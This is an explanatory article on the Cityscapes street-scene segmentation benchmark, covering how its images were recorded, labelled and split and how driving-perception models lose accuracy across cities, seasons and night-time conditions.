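# Cityscapes and how driving-perception models fare when the city or the weather changes

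## What perception models do and how a change of place or weather is measured

Cityscapes is a collection of street images from 50 cities, most of them German, in which human annotators have marked the pixels as road, person, car and so on. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presented it as a benchmark for the vision systems of self-driving cars, and researchers still train and test models on it ten years later. They also often use it as a starting point for studying how much accuracy a model loses when the city, camera, weather or light differs from its training images. That loss matters outside the benchmark because cars travel between cities and drive in the rain.

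### From image to labels

Perception software turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings that the rest of the driving system can use. A camera image is a grid of pixels, each holding a red, a green and a blue value. In semantic segmentation, the central task in Cityscapes, a network computes a score for each class at each pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. Cityscapes evaluates 19 classes. Eight are people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus and train. The other eleven describe the setting: sky, vegetation, terrain (such as grass or soil), road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light.

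A semantic segmentation map does not separate objects of the same class, so two cars parked bumper to bumper appear as a single patch of "car". In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) distinguish countable "things" from uncountable "stuff" such as sky or grass, and describe semantic segmentation as treating everything as stuff. Object detection draws a box around each countable object and names its class. Instance segmentation traces each object's outline instead. Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel a class and, for countable objects, an object number, so no two objects can share a pixel. The official Cityscapes website lists pixel-level, instance-level and panoptic labelling among the dataset's intended uses, but most work on new cities and bad weather reports results for semantic segmentation.

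### How the score works

The obvious score would be the share of pixels with the right label. Road, buildings and sky fill so much of a street image, though, that a model could do well on that measure and miss every cyclist. Researchers therefore score each class separately, with intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the class "car", TP (true positives) counts the pixels that both the model and the annotator label as car. FP (false positives) counts those that only the model labels as car, and FN (false negatives) those that only the annotator does. Suppose a model gets 60 car pixels right, adds 20 that belong to something else and misses 20. Its IoU is 60 / (60 + 20 + 20), or 60%. IoU is stricter than measuring only the share of true car pixels that the model found or the share of its car labels that were correct, both of which are 75% here. Cordts and colleagues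 add up the pixels over the whole test set before dividing, and leave out any pixel that the annotators marked as void, for instance because they could not tell what it showed.

The mean of the 19 class scores is the mIoU, the main measure in nearly all of this literature. Below, a "point" means one percentage point of mIoU unless another measure is named.

Cordts and colleagues built a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs the most frequent label at each pixel position in the training set. It scores 80.0% on road, because the road is nearly always at the bottom of the picture, but zero on 13 of the 19 classes. Averaging over all the classes gives it an mIoU of 10.1%.

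Equal weighting also means that a rare class counts as much as road. If one class drops from 80% to 23% and the other 18 don't change, the mIoU falls by 57 / 19, or 3 points. It would also fall by 3 points if every class lost 3. The same drop can therefore mean that a model has become slightly worse at everything or much worse at recognizing trams, and the difference would matter a good deal to a driver.

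Real results show the same pattern. Cordts and colleagues trained the FCN-8s network once on 500 finely labelled images and once on 3,475, then tested both versions on the same test set. The table gives the IoU in percent for some classes, and the last column divides each class's gain by 19.

| Class | 500 images | 3,475 images | Gain | Contribution to mIoU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 95.9 | 97.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
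| Car | 89.9 | 92.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Wall | 23.1 | 34.9 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Truck | 22.8 | 35.3 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Train | 29.6 | 46.5 | 16.9 | 0.9 |
| All 19 classes | 58.3 | 65.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The wall, truck and train classes, all uncommon in the images, account for more than 2 of the 7 points. A difference of a few points between two cities may likewise come from a handful of trucks or trams, so a reader needs the class scores to identify the cause.

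Object size also distorts IoU within a class. A pedestrian close to the car covers far more pixels than one at the end of the street, so the near one affects the IoU for "person" much more. To correct this, Cordts and colleagues devised a second score, iIoU, which gives the pixels of small objects more weight and those of large objects less. The best network in their 2016 comparison scored 78.9% IoU on "person" but 56.3% iIoU. Few later studies of new cities or weather report iIoU, though some report related figures. *Semantic Prism* (2026), which builds a segmentation model on top of an image generator, gives a separate mean for thin and rare classes beside the usual mIoU.

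### What can shift between two places

Distribution shift, or domain shift, is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the joint probability P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y is its labels. This definition covers three different situations on a street.

The images may change while the correct labels stay the same. Wet asphalt, for example, reflects headlights and looks little like dry asphalt, but it is still road. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the probability of a label given the input stays the same.

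Alternatively, the classes may become more or less frequent. Cordts and colleagues found fewer people and more vegetation in KITTI, an earlier dataset with much suburban traffic, than in the inner-city scenes of Cityscapes. If each class still looks the same and only its share has changed, this is called prior probability shift, and Bayes' theorem can correct the model's predictions if the new shares are known. For example, if a model gives a pixel a 30% chance of being a person, and people made up 2% of pixels in the old town but make up 1% in the new one, the corrected chance is about 17.5%.

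Lastly, a label may change its meaning. The University of Cambridge's *Motion-based Segmentation and Recognition Dataset* (CamVid) has one class for "SUV / pickup truck" and another for "Truck / bus". In Cityscapes, an SUV is a car, a pickup is a truck, and buses have their own class. A Cityscapes model that labels an SUV as "car" is therefore correct under the Cityscapes definitions but wrong under CamVid's. *Shift Happens* lists changes in the relation between input and label among the hard cases because no general formula can undo them. Researchers usually merge or drop classes until the two label lists match, which removes the worst conflicts but loses detail.

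These definitions are exact but give an engineer little idea of where to look. In *3DLabelProp*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2025) divide shifts more practically into appearance, scene and sensor shifts. They developed these categories for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the categories also apply to cameras with small changes.

Appearance shift means that the same kind of object looks different in different places or conditions. German and American trucks, for example, have visibly different shapes. Changes in season and time of day also cause appearance shift. It affects cameras more than lidar, because lidar does not depend on daylight or colour.

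Scene shift is a change in which objects are present and where. Traffic lights are common in town and rare on a freeway. In a German suburb pedestrians mostly keep to the sidewalk, while on a university campus in China they appear all over the scene. A model trained mostly on images with people at the edges may do worse when people walk through the middle.

Sensor shift comes from differences in equipment, such as a camera's focal length, exposure time or mounting position. CamVid images contain a lot of sky, which Cordts and colleagues attribute to cameras with a comparatively tall field of view. Lidar allows a cleaner test because researchers can thin out a scan without changing the street. When Sanchez and colleagues thinned the test scans of a German dataset, the mIoU of one standard network fell from 58.3% to 52.7%. The location, objects and labels were identical, so the 5.6-point drop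 is due to resolution alone.

Weather can cause more than one of these kinds of shift. Snow changes how a sidewalk looks and reduces the number of cyclists on the road, and a water droplet on the lens changes the camera's optics. Moving to another country can also cause all the shifts at once, so a single drop in mIoU between two datasets is little evidence of which shift caused it.

### Source, target and the gap between two models

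In studies of shift, the source is the labelled training data and the target is the different data on which the model must work. The simplest experiment is to train a model on the source and run it on the target without adjustment, which is called the source-only model. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020), a review, describes this approach as "hoping that no adaptation is needed" and reports that it performs poorly even under small visual shifts.

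A model may score low on the target partly because the target is harder. At night, even a human annotator struggles with parts of an image. Papers therefore compare the source-only model with an oracle, which is a model trained on labelled target images. Suppose a model scores 80% on its source and 60% on night images, and an oracle trained on labelled night images scores 65%. Then 15 points of the 20-point drop come from darkness itself and 5 from the lack of suitable training. Those 5 points are the gap that better training might close. Papers were already using this comparison in 2018, with Cityscapes as the target. *DCAN* (2018) lists "Source" and "Oracle" results beside its own, and *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) prints the "mIoU Gap" to the oracle in a separate column.

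*VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) used GTA5, a set of labelled images from a video game, as the source and Cityscapes as the target. It used a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on a large and varied set of images. The source-only version reached 71.8% and the oracle 85.0%, a gap of 13.2 points.

That gap depends on the training as much as on the target. When Englert and Dubbelman added two more synthetic datasets to the source data, the source-only score rose to 75.9% and the gap shrank to 9.1 points, although the Cityscapes images stayed the same. *DCAN* notes that source-only baselines differ between papers even for the same network, because the experimental settings differ. A gap calculated from one paper's source-only score and another's oracle score is therefore unreliable.

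The oracle has a weakness too, because it learns the labelling habits of the target's annotators as well as the look of the target's streets. Englert and Dubbelman found that Cityscapes annotators had labelled fences as solid areas in some images and traced the bars in others. They also found a motorcycle labelled as a bicycle. To estimate the effect of such inconsistencies, they trained a "cross-domain oracle" on labelled real images from several other driving datasets and none from Cityscapes. It scored 83.0%, 2 points below the ordinary oracle. They suggest that differences in labelling may explain part of the gap. The experiment doesn't show how large a part, since the streets and cameras differed as well, but a gap of a point or two to the oracle is weak evidence that a model fails to recognize anything.

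Methods for closing the gap differ in what data they may use during training. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled images of the target. Domain generalization, as Schwonberg and Gottschalk define it in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), uses only source data and aims at several unseen targets. Adaptation is a realistic test for a company that plans to launch in Lisbon, because it can send a camera car there first. Nobody can photograph every storm and every junction in advance, so those cases require generalization. The distinction is less clear in practice. Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that many generalization methods for models trained on synthetic images also use real photographs during training, which gives those methods an advantage and makes scores hard to compare.

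### Why the earlier datasets could not compare cities

To measure the effect of a new city, researchers need to test a model in a city it was not trained on, preferably with the same camera and label list in both places. The best-known driving datasets with pixel labels before 2016 each came from one city, so they did not allow this test.

CamVid, from Cambridge, has a little over ten minutes of video, with 701 labelled frames and 32 classes. For most of the footage the labelled frames are one second apart, so neighbouring frames show much the same stretch of street. Daimler Urban Segmentation (DUS), from Heidelberg, has 500 labelled greyscale images from a single video sequence, with only five classes.

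Of these datasets, KITTI had the most ambitious equipment, with a laser scanner and four cameras on the car. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it in and around Karlsruhe, in daytime, on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011 (*Vision meets Robotics*). They left night, tunnels, fog and rain for later. KITTI had no official pixel labels at the time of the Cityscapes paper. Several independent groups had labelled about 700 frames between them, and Cordts and colleagues had to map those labels onto broad categories to compare the datasets.

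A researcher could test on frames held back from any of these sets, but they would show the same town in much the same season. Training on Cambridge and testing on Karlsruhe would change the city, but also the country, the camera and the list of classes. If the score dropped, the researcher could not tell which of these changes had caused it.

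## How the Cityscapes images were recorded, chosen and labelled

To make Cityscapes, researchers at the carmaker Daimler, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and two German universities, TU Darmstadt and TU Dresden, drove one camera system through 50 cities and labelled the images with one list of classes, so that results from different cities could be compared. *Dataset released* (Cordts, 2016) announced the download on 20 February 2016. The team decided which weather to avoid, which scenes to pick and what counts as a road, and those decisions affect all later measurements made with the data.

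### The camera and the drives

Cordts and colleagues mounted a stereo camera with two image sensors, 22 cm apart, behind the windshield of the recording car. A near object shifts more between the two views than a distant one, so software can calculate depth from each pair of images. The download includes ready-made depth maps. Each 2-megapixel sensor records 17 frames a second, and the released images are 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high. The team recalibrated the cameras on site before every recording session to keep the geometry accurate.

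Resolution matters most for thin and distant objects. Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct label maps to an eighth of their width and height, enlarged them again and scored the result as a prediction. The mIoU was still 90.7%, but the IoU for poles was only 69.5%. When they trained their FCN-8s network on half-size images, its mIoU fell from 65.3% to 61.9%. A car with a coarser camera would therefore lose some accuracy even on streets from the training set.

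The original recordings have 16-bit colour depth, which preserves detail in very dark and very bright parts of a scene. For compatibility with older datasets, the team also released 8-bit versions, compressed with a logarithmic curve. These became the standard input, and every baseline network in the 2016 paper used them. The team chose the compression separately for each image to make labelling easier, though Cordts and colleagues acknowledge that this also made the images less realistic. Because a car's camera does not adjust every frame for a human viewer, the per-image compression may hide some of the differences in exposure that occur on the road.

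The car also logged its GPS position, its own motion and the outside temperature, which is the closest thing to a weather label in the metadata. The team recorded only in daylight, over several months in spring, summer and fall. It chose not to record in heavy rain or snow because it believed such conditions need specialized techniques and datasets, which other groups have since supplied. The Cityscapes website lists the conditions as "good/medium weather". A high score on the benchmark therefore does not show that a model works at night or in a snowstorm.

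### How the team chose the frames

The car recorded several hundred thousand frames, of which about 270,000 are available to users, according to Cityscapes' *Terms and Conditions*. Most have no labels. The team picked 5,000 frames by hand from 27 of the cities for detailed labelling, looking for a wide variety of objects, backgrounds and street layouts. Each is the 20th frame in a 30-frame clip lasting 1.8 seconds. The download includes the whole clip, so researchers can also use the motion before and after the labelled frame.

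The 5,000 frames are not fully independent of one another. According to the documentation of the Cityscapes scripts, the team recorded many short sequences in some cities and a few very long ones in others. One Bielefeld image in Dataset Ninja's *Cityscapes Dataset*, a third-party catalogue of the data, has the frame number 21,221. At 17 frames a second, that is about 21 minutes into a single drive. Labelled images from a city with long sequences can share the same light and traffic.

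In the other 23 cities, the team chose one frame every 20 seconds or 20 metres, whichever came first. The time limit applied only when the car averaged less than 1 metre per second, as in traffic jams and at red lights. This gave about 20,000 frames (19,998 in the download), which received only rough labels. Because the frames were at most 20 metres apart, they cover at most about 400 km of street, and neighbouring frames often show the same houses.

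Choosing the images by hand favoured busy scenes. The finely labelled training and validation images contain an average of 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles, compared with 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI. Part of that difference comes from filming inner cities instead of suburbs, but Cordts and colleagues describe their dataset as "biased towards busy and cluttered scenes". The scenes also vary widely. When the team predicted each test image's labels by copying those of the training image with the most similar label map, the mIoU was only 21.3%.

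That variety suits a benchmark, since a test full of empty streets would hardly separate good models from bad ones, but it makes the dataset a poor sample of ordinary driving. Researchers cannot convert a Cityscapes score into errors per kilometre, because the hand-picked frames do not show how often such scenes occur along a route. The direction of the bias is also unclear, because crowded scenes are harder but give a model more examples of pedestrians to train on than randomly chosen frames would. If researchers then test the model on a dataset of frames taken at regular intervals, part of any change in the score comes from the different way of choosing frames rather than from the new place. The 20,000 roughly labelled frames are closer to a fair sample of the streets, but the benchmark uses them only for training.

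### How annotators drew the labels

For the fine labels, annotators drew polygons around objects, working from the back of the scene to the front. They might outline a building first, running the line loosely behind a parked car, and then draw the car's polygon on top, so that the car's edge became the boundary for both. They never had to trace a boundary twice, and the order of the polygons records which object is in front. Annotation and quality control took more than 1.5 hours per image, or at least 7,500 hours for the whole set.

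The team made the coarse labels with an outside partner, Pallas Ludens, according to the examples page on the Cityscapes website. They allowed less than 7 minutes per image. The only firm rule was that each polygon had to stay within a single class, so annotators kept clear of the boundaries. As a result, 67.5% of the pixels have a label, compared with 97.1% in the fine set. The team also labelled all the finely annotated images coarsely, and 97% of the pixels labelled in the coarse version had the same class in the fine one.

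For some purposes, coarse labels were a reasonable substitute for fine ones. Cordts and colleagues trained FCN-8s on the 20,000 coarse images alone, which had taken 1,300 hours to label, and it reached an mIoU of 58.0%. Trained on 500 fine images, which had taken 750 hours to label, it reached 58.3%. The gap was larger on iIoU, which gives small objects more weight. The coarse version scored 31.8% and the fine version 37.4%, because coarse labels leave out small and distant objects.

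To check the consistency of the fine labels, different annotators labelled 30 images a second time. The two versions agreed on 96% of all pixels, and on 98% once the team excluded pixels that either annotator had marked as void. Annotators could choose void wherever they were unsure, so the 98% figure covers only the clearer parts of the images.

Two annotators can agree on 98% of pixels and still disagree about small objects. The remaining 2% of a full image is about 42,000 pixels. In Dataset Ninja's statistics the average labelled person covers 0.2% of the image, so the disagreement could cover an area the size of ten pedestrians. Cordts and colleagues do not report the agreement for each class, and a sample of 30 images probably contains very few trams or trucks. The test therefore does not provide a human mIoU, which would be the natural comparison for a network that scores above 80%.

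### What the classes mean

Annotators used 30 classes, of which the benchmark scores 19. Eight of the others are fairly specific: parking areas, rail tracks, caravans, trailers, guard rails, bridges, tunnels and groups of poles. The remaining three, "ground", "dynamic" and "static", are catch-alls. "Dynamic", for example, covers movable things that have no other class, such as animals, strollers, luggage and trash bins. The evaluation ignores all eleven, so a model could label every animal as road and still get a perfect mIoU.

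Some Cityscapes definitions cause trouble when researchers combine the dataset with other data. Cityscapes labels anyone who relies on a device to move as a "rider", including cyclists and people on horses, on skateboards or in wheelchairs, but someone pushing a bicycle is a "person". A dataset with a single class for all people therefore conflicts with Cityscapes in the same way as CamVid's vehicle classes do.

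Tram rails are another example, because rails set in an ordinary street count as "road". Tracks count as "rail track" only if other vehicles normally can't drive on them, and the benchmark does not score that class. A model trained on data with a separate label for all rails would therefore get a lower IoU on "road" in Cityscapes, even if it identified the rails correctly.

Annotators also had to ignore holes in objects. Sky that shows through leaves is "vegetation", and a driver visible through a car window is "car". The rule keeps the polygons simple, but a network that correctly finds a patch of sky between two branches loses points. The same rule applies to fences, so annotators departed from it in the images where Englert and Dubbelman found carefully traced bars.

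### The splits and how German they are

The team divided the 5,000 finely labelled images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Researchers use the validation images to compare versions of a model during development. They never see the test labels, and upload their predictions to a server for scoring. Each city belongs entirely to one split, so the official test uses only cities that the model has not trained on. The team aimed for a similar mix of city sizes, regions and times of year in each split, and checked the balance by running a trained network on parts of the test set.

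The download sorts the images into folders by split and city. The numbers of images per city come from Dataset Ninja.

| Split | Images | Cities, with number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,975 | Strasbourg 365, Bremen 316, Hamburg 248, Düsseldorf 221, Hanover 196, Stuttgart 196, Aachen 174, Cologne 154, Tübingen 144, Weimar 142, Zurich 122, Jena 119, Erfurt 109, Krefeld 99, Bochum 96, Ulm 95, Mönchengladbach 94, Darmstadt 85 |
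| Validation | 500 | Frankfurt 267, Münster 174, Lindau 59 |
| Test | 1,525 | Berlin 544, Munich 398, Mainz 298, Bielefeld 181, Leverkusen 58, Bonn 46 |

Of these 27 cities, 25 are in Germany. The other two, Strasbourg in France and Zurich in Switzerland, together provide 487 images, just under 10% of the total. Strasbourg lies on the German border, and Zurich is less than an hour's drive from it. The 23 coarsely labelled cities include Saarbrücken, Nuremberg, Erlangen, Bamberg and Dortmund. The terms of use describe the dataset as a whole as coming from German, French and Swiss cities.

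The two cities outside Germany are in the training split, so every validation and test image comes from Germany. An official Cityscapes score therefore measures how well a model does in unfamiliar German cities after training mostly on other German cities, with the same camera, national traffic signs and kind of weather. This is a mild test of generalization, and it doesn't measure how the model would do in a nearby foreign city such as Lyon or a very different one such as Mumbai.

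The scores also depend on very few cities. Frankfurt provides more than half of the validation images, and Berlin and Munich provide 62% of the test images. Because the test labels are secret, many studies report validation scores, which come from Frankfurt, Münster and the small town of Lindau. The 500 validation images may be enough to rank two networks on those streets, but three cities are too few to estimate how much accuracy varies from one city to the next.

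### Later additions

Researchers have since added several kinds of labels to the same images. The Cityscapes team announced a panoptic benchmark on its website in May 2019. The fine labels already separated individual people and vehicles, so a script could convert them to the panoptic format without anyone drawing new labels.

*CityPersons* (2017) added boxes around pedestrians in all 5,000 finely labelled Cityscapes images, for pedestrian detection research. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts about 23,089 boxes in the CityPersons training and validation sets, covering pedestrians, riders, seated people and people in unusual postures. The 2023 paper also lists CityPersons as covering three countries, only by day and in dry weather. A later dataset, EuroCity Persons, covers 12 countries and includes night and wet weather.

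Cityscapes 3D followed in August 2020, with three-dimensional boxes that show where all types of vehicles are on the street as well as in the image. The Cityscapes team opened a benchmark for this task that October. Other groups have added artificial fog and rain to the images. None of these extensions added new streets, so results on them have the same geographic limits as the original benchmark.

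### Errors in the labels

The terms of use state that the dataset may contain errors, and several groups have searched for them automatically. The usual approach is to train a network on most of the labels and look for the few that differ strongly from its predictions. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) applied a segmentation network called DeepLabV3+ to images it had not been trained on, then scored each image's label quality based mainly on the pixels whose labels the network rated least likely. In some of the lowest-scoring images, annotators had left areas of road, sky, car or sidewalk unlabelled.

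Unlabelled pixels do little harm to an evaluation, because the benchmark ignores them. Wrong labels do more harm, because correct predictions are then counted as errors. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) reports examples in which annotators missed an object or gave it the wrong class.

*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network to spot random damage to correct labels, then runs that network on the real labels. This led to the discovery of 459 label errors in Cityscapes and a revised version of the labels. That is a small number for a dataset with 31,824 labelled cars and 21,417 labelled persons, by Dataset Ninja's count, but nobody knows how many errors remain. The errors may also matter more if they fall in rare classes. Scores measured on the corrected labels are not directly comparable with ten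 years of scores measured on the originals.

### Licence, faces and number plates

Cityscapes is free, but users have to register. The *Register* page asks for a work or university email address so that staff can check the applicant's research interest. The terms of use admit only people affiliated with a body that pursues scientific interests, but the licence printed below them also allows non-academic users and "personal experimentation". Both documents forbid users to pass the images on.

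The licence also prohibits commercial use of the dataset and of any derivative work. Users may share derivative works, such as trained models, as long as nobody can reconstruct the images from them. On a plain reading, a carmaker may publish a paper about a network trained on Cityscapes but may not sell a car that uses the network. The scores of the research models in this literature are at best indirect evidence about the systems in commercial vehicles, because carmakers have to train those systems on other data.

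The standard images show people's faces and cars' number plates. The mapping company Mapillary has blurred both in a second version, but according to the documentation of the Cityscapes scripts, researchers should compute their results on the originals and use the blurred images only for illustration. Under the terms, each user is responsible for complying with European data protection law. Users may not try to identify anyone, for example by tracing a car's owner, and must anonymize any image before publishing it. Anyone who finds themselves or their belongings in the data can write to the address on the Cityscapes *Contact* page, and the team promises to remove the images from its servers immediately.

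## Unseen cities recorded with the same cameras

The cleanest way to measure how a new city affects a model's score is to keep the camera and labelling rules fixed and change only the place or the season. Cityscapes allows this because it uses one camera system and one list of classes, so a drop in score can't come from a different lens or a different definition of "truck". The disadvantage is that the change is mild, for example from Frankfurt to Berlin in similar weather.

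### The 2016 test of region, city size and season

Cordts and colleagues ran such a test to check whether their splits were balanced. They trained a fully convolutional network, the basis of most leading methods at the time, on the 500 validation images from Frankfurt, Münster and Lindau, then scored it on the whole test set and on eight parts of it. These parts covered the extremes of four characteristics: large and small cities, west and east, north and south, and the beginning and end of the year.

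Cordts and colleagues report that scores varied by less than 1.5 points, often much less, with region and city size. Time of year made a larger difference, and the network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set.

The researchers suspected that lighting was responsible. Fall in Germany is often cloudy, and clouds soften the shadows and bright patches that direct sun creates on a street. They used the outside temperature recorded by the car as a proxy for cloud cover. The score rose by 4.5 points on images from cold days, which they assumed were cloudy, and fell by 0.9 points on images from warm, sunny days. They also trained networks specifically for each condition. These networks did better on test images from their own condition but not on the balanced test set.

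These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because light is not the only thing in the images that varies with temperature. On cold days, trees have fewer leaves and people wear thicker coats. Comparing cloudy and sunny images taken at the same temperature would be a better check. Chance may also affect the results, since a single rare class can change the mIoU of a small subset by several points.

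The regional result is also weaker than it looks. The test set has only six cities, so the eastern images must come largely from Berlin and the southern ones largely from Munich. Berlin makes up 36% of the test set, which pulls the overall score towards its own. If Berlin's score differed from the overall score by 1.4 points, it would differ from that of the other five cities by about 2.2 points.

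A bigger limitation is that the test has no score for familiar cities. It compares new cities only with one another, and they were about equally hard. The eight subsets would have looked alike even if the network's score had dropped ten points outside Frankfurt, Münster and Lindau. The experiment was enough to check the splits, but it can't show that moving to a new German city doesn't lower accuracy. The network was also weak by current standards. Models now usually train on about six times as many Cityscapes images and score far higher, so the effects of season and region could be larger or smaller for them.

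### The official score since 2016

The official test score measures performance on unseen cities. The best baseline in the 2016 paper, a network called Dilation10, reached 67.1%. In January 2018, Mapillary's *New Benchmarks for Semantic Segmentation Models* announced first place with 82.0%, an early gain of almost 15 points in about two years.

Scores did not rise by another 15 points. An entry from Qualcomm, based on a method published in 2021, scored 85.8%. By December 2024, the official Cityscapes leaderboard included an anonymous entry named GEELY-ATC-SEG at 86.7% and at least eight others between 86.1% and 86.5%. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* page still invites submissions, but the leading entries now differ by a few tenths of a point.

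Much of the early gain came from large vehicles. ResNet-38, a later network than Dilation10, reached 80.6% after training on both the fine and the coarse labels. Between the two networks, the official IoU scores rose from 45.5% to 75.2% for trucks, from 53.4% to 87.6% for buses and from 47.7% to 81.9% for trains. These three classes contributed 5.2 of the 13.5 points gained. Road, which had almost no room to improve, rose only from 97.6% to 98.7%.

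More cities may have helped with this. The coarse labels add 23 cities, and the leaderboard lists a network called LRR-4x both with and without them. Adding the coarse data raised its score from 69.7% to 71.8%, and trucks, buses and trains accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. But the coarse data also added more images, so the benefit may come from training on more images of these vehicles rather than on more cities.

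Models normally don't train on the validation cities either, and their scores there are similar to their scores on the test cities. InternImage-H, a large model published in 2023, scored 87.0% on the validation set and 86.1% on the test set. A high score on unfamiliar German streets no longer requires a specialist research system. The software company Ultralytics reports up to 83.6% on the validation set for its ready-made YOLO26 models.

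Without a human mIoU for comparison, it is unclear whether the plateau means models have learned everything the images can teach, or how far scores are from the best achievable. Some of the remaining errors are errors in the labels. Models can also still improve on small objects. GEELY-ATC-SEG scored 73.9% on iIoU, far above Dilation10's 42.0% but well below 100%.

The leaderboard has also become a less strict test of new places. InternImage-H was pretrained on 427 million images from public collections, then trained on Mapillary Vistas, another street dataset, and finally on Cityscapes. The 427 million images probably include photographs of Berlin and Munich. The leaderboard has columns for the use of coarse labels, depth and video, but none for outside data. The rise from 67% to 87% therefore reflects both better networks and much broader training data, and the ranking doesn't show how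 much each contributed.

### Region and night in EuroCity Persons

Unlike the Cityscapes test, EuroCity Persons includes a comparison with familiar places, though for detecting pedestrians instead of labelling pixels. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings from 31 cities in 12 European countries, made in all four seasons, by day and by night. The dataset has more than 47,300 images with about 238,200 people marked by hand. The team took every 80th frame, or one every four seconds, without selecting interesting scenes, so the images are closer to ordinary driving than those of Cityscapes.

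The standard benchmark uses the same cities for training and testing. The researchers cut each city's recordings into chunks of at least 20 minutes and divided every chunk into 60% training, 10% validation and 30% test images. A model tested this way has already been trained on other streets in the same city, often from the same drive. The researchers ran a separate experiment to study the effect of geography.

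EuroCity Persons compares two groups of cities with similar seasons, weather, times of day and numbers of people. The western group is Basel, Cologne, Dresden, Nuremberg, Stuttgart, Ulm and Würzburg, and the eastern group is Bratislava, Budapest, Ljubljana, Prague and Zagreb. One version of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, was trained on 15,000 pedestrians from the western cities and another on 15,000 from the eastern cities. Both versions were tested in both regions, and the experiment was repeated with 20 different divisions of the recordings.

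The measure is the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. A detector can find more pedestrians by allowing more false alarms, so the measure takes the geometric mean of the share of pedestrians missed at nine false-alarm rates, from one per 100 images to one per image. It counts only people taller than 40 pixels and less than 40% hidden.

| Training images | Miss rate in the west (%) | Miss rate in the east (%) |
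|---|---|---|
| West | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| East | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| Both | 12.4 | 9.8 |

The western and eastern models each did better in their own region. The local model's miss rate was 1.7 points lower than the other model's in the west and 2.0 points lower in the east. Braun and colleagues tested whether such differences could arise by chance and obtained p-values of 0.0098 and 0.0020. These probably overstate the certainty, since the 20 divisions reuse the same recordings and are not independent.

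The table also shows why testing one model in two places isn't enough. The western model missed fewer pedestrians in the east (11.2%) than at home (12.8%) because the eastern test images were easier. The eastern model's 9.2% on those images confirms this, and also shows that the western model still did worse there than a local one.

Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to region, but it could instead come from training on the particular cities tested. They split each city's recordings between training and testing, so each model's home-region test used cities that were also in its training data, such as Prague and Budapest for the eastern model. Holding out one city in each region would separate the two explanations. The regions are also close together. Dresden, in the western group, is only about 120 km from Prague. The experiment left out Barcelona, Rome and Amsterdam, which are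 also in the dataset, so the 2-point difference is an estimate for a short move within central Europe.

*Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) presents a large collection of driving data from several European countries, which could also support this kind of test.

Darkness had a much larger effect than region. In a second experiment, Braun and colleagues trained the same detector on day images, night images or both. They reduced the day and combined training sets to the size of the smaller night set.

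| Training images | Miss rate at night (%) | Miss rate by day (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| Day | 33.4 | 14.5 |
| Both | 23.1 | 14.6 |

The model trained on daytime images missed a third of the pedestrians at night, 14.8 percentage points more than the model trained on night images. That gap is at least seven times the increase from changing region. By day, the night-trained model missed 6.8 points more than the day-trained model. Training on both sets of images gave almost the same daytime result as training on day images alone, and it removed about 10 points of the 14.8-point gap at night.

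Even with suitable training, night remained harder than day, at 18.6% against 14.5%. Part of the gap may also come from image processing, because the team used the same camera for both but compressed its 16-bit images with different settings.

In another comparison from the same paper, the labelling rules change too. CityPersons, the set of pedestrian boxes for Cityscapes, uses images from a similar camera, but its boxes all have the same proportions, while those in EuroCity Persons follow each person's outline. A detector trained on EuroCity Persons had a miss rate of 22.5% on CityPersons, compared with 17.2% for one trained on CityPersons itself, despite having far more training data. This 5.3-point gap is more than twice the regional one, and the different box conventions could explain much of it. Further training on CityPersons lowered the first detector's miss rate to 14.9%.

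### Treating each city as a separate domain

Researchers in federated learning use the city folders of Cityscapes for another kind of test, which simulates cars in different cities seeing different streets. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes to a central server, which averages them. A car could thus contribute to a shared model without uploading its images.

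In *FedDrive*, Fantauzzo, Fanì and colleagues (2022) simulated 144 cars, eight for each of the 18 training cities, and gave each car 10 to 45 images from its city. For comparison, they also distributed the images at random among 146 cars. They tested the shared model on the 500 images from the three validation cities, which were not among any car's training images.

The model reached 45.6% when the training images were distributed randomly among the cars and 43.3% when each car had images from only one city. The 2.3-point difference is less than twice the standard deviation of the scores, which was 1.3 to 1.7 points over the last 100 rounds of training. It reflects how the training images were divided rather than the effect of moving to a new city, because both models were tested on the same three new cities.

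A method called SiloBN had a larger effect, raising the score from 43.3% to 52.9%. Many networks contain normalization layers, which subtract the mean from each internal signal and divide by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive values in a similar range. Ordinary federated averaging mixes these means and standard deviations across all cars, while SiloBN keeps them separate and recalculates them from a new city's images, without labels.

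Much of that gain must come from fixing a weakness in the federated training, because SiloBN also gained 7.2 points on the randomly distributed version, where the cars had no city differences to overcome. The gain therefore does not measure the size of the gap between cities. SiloBN is also a form of adaptation, since it needs images from the new city before it can work.

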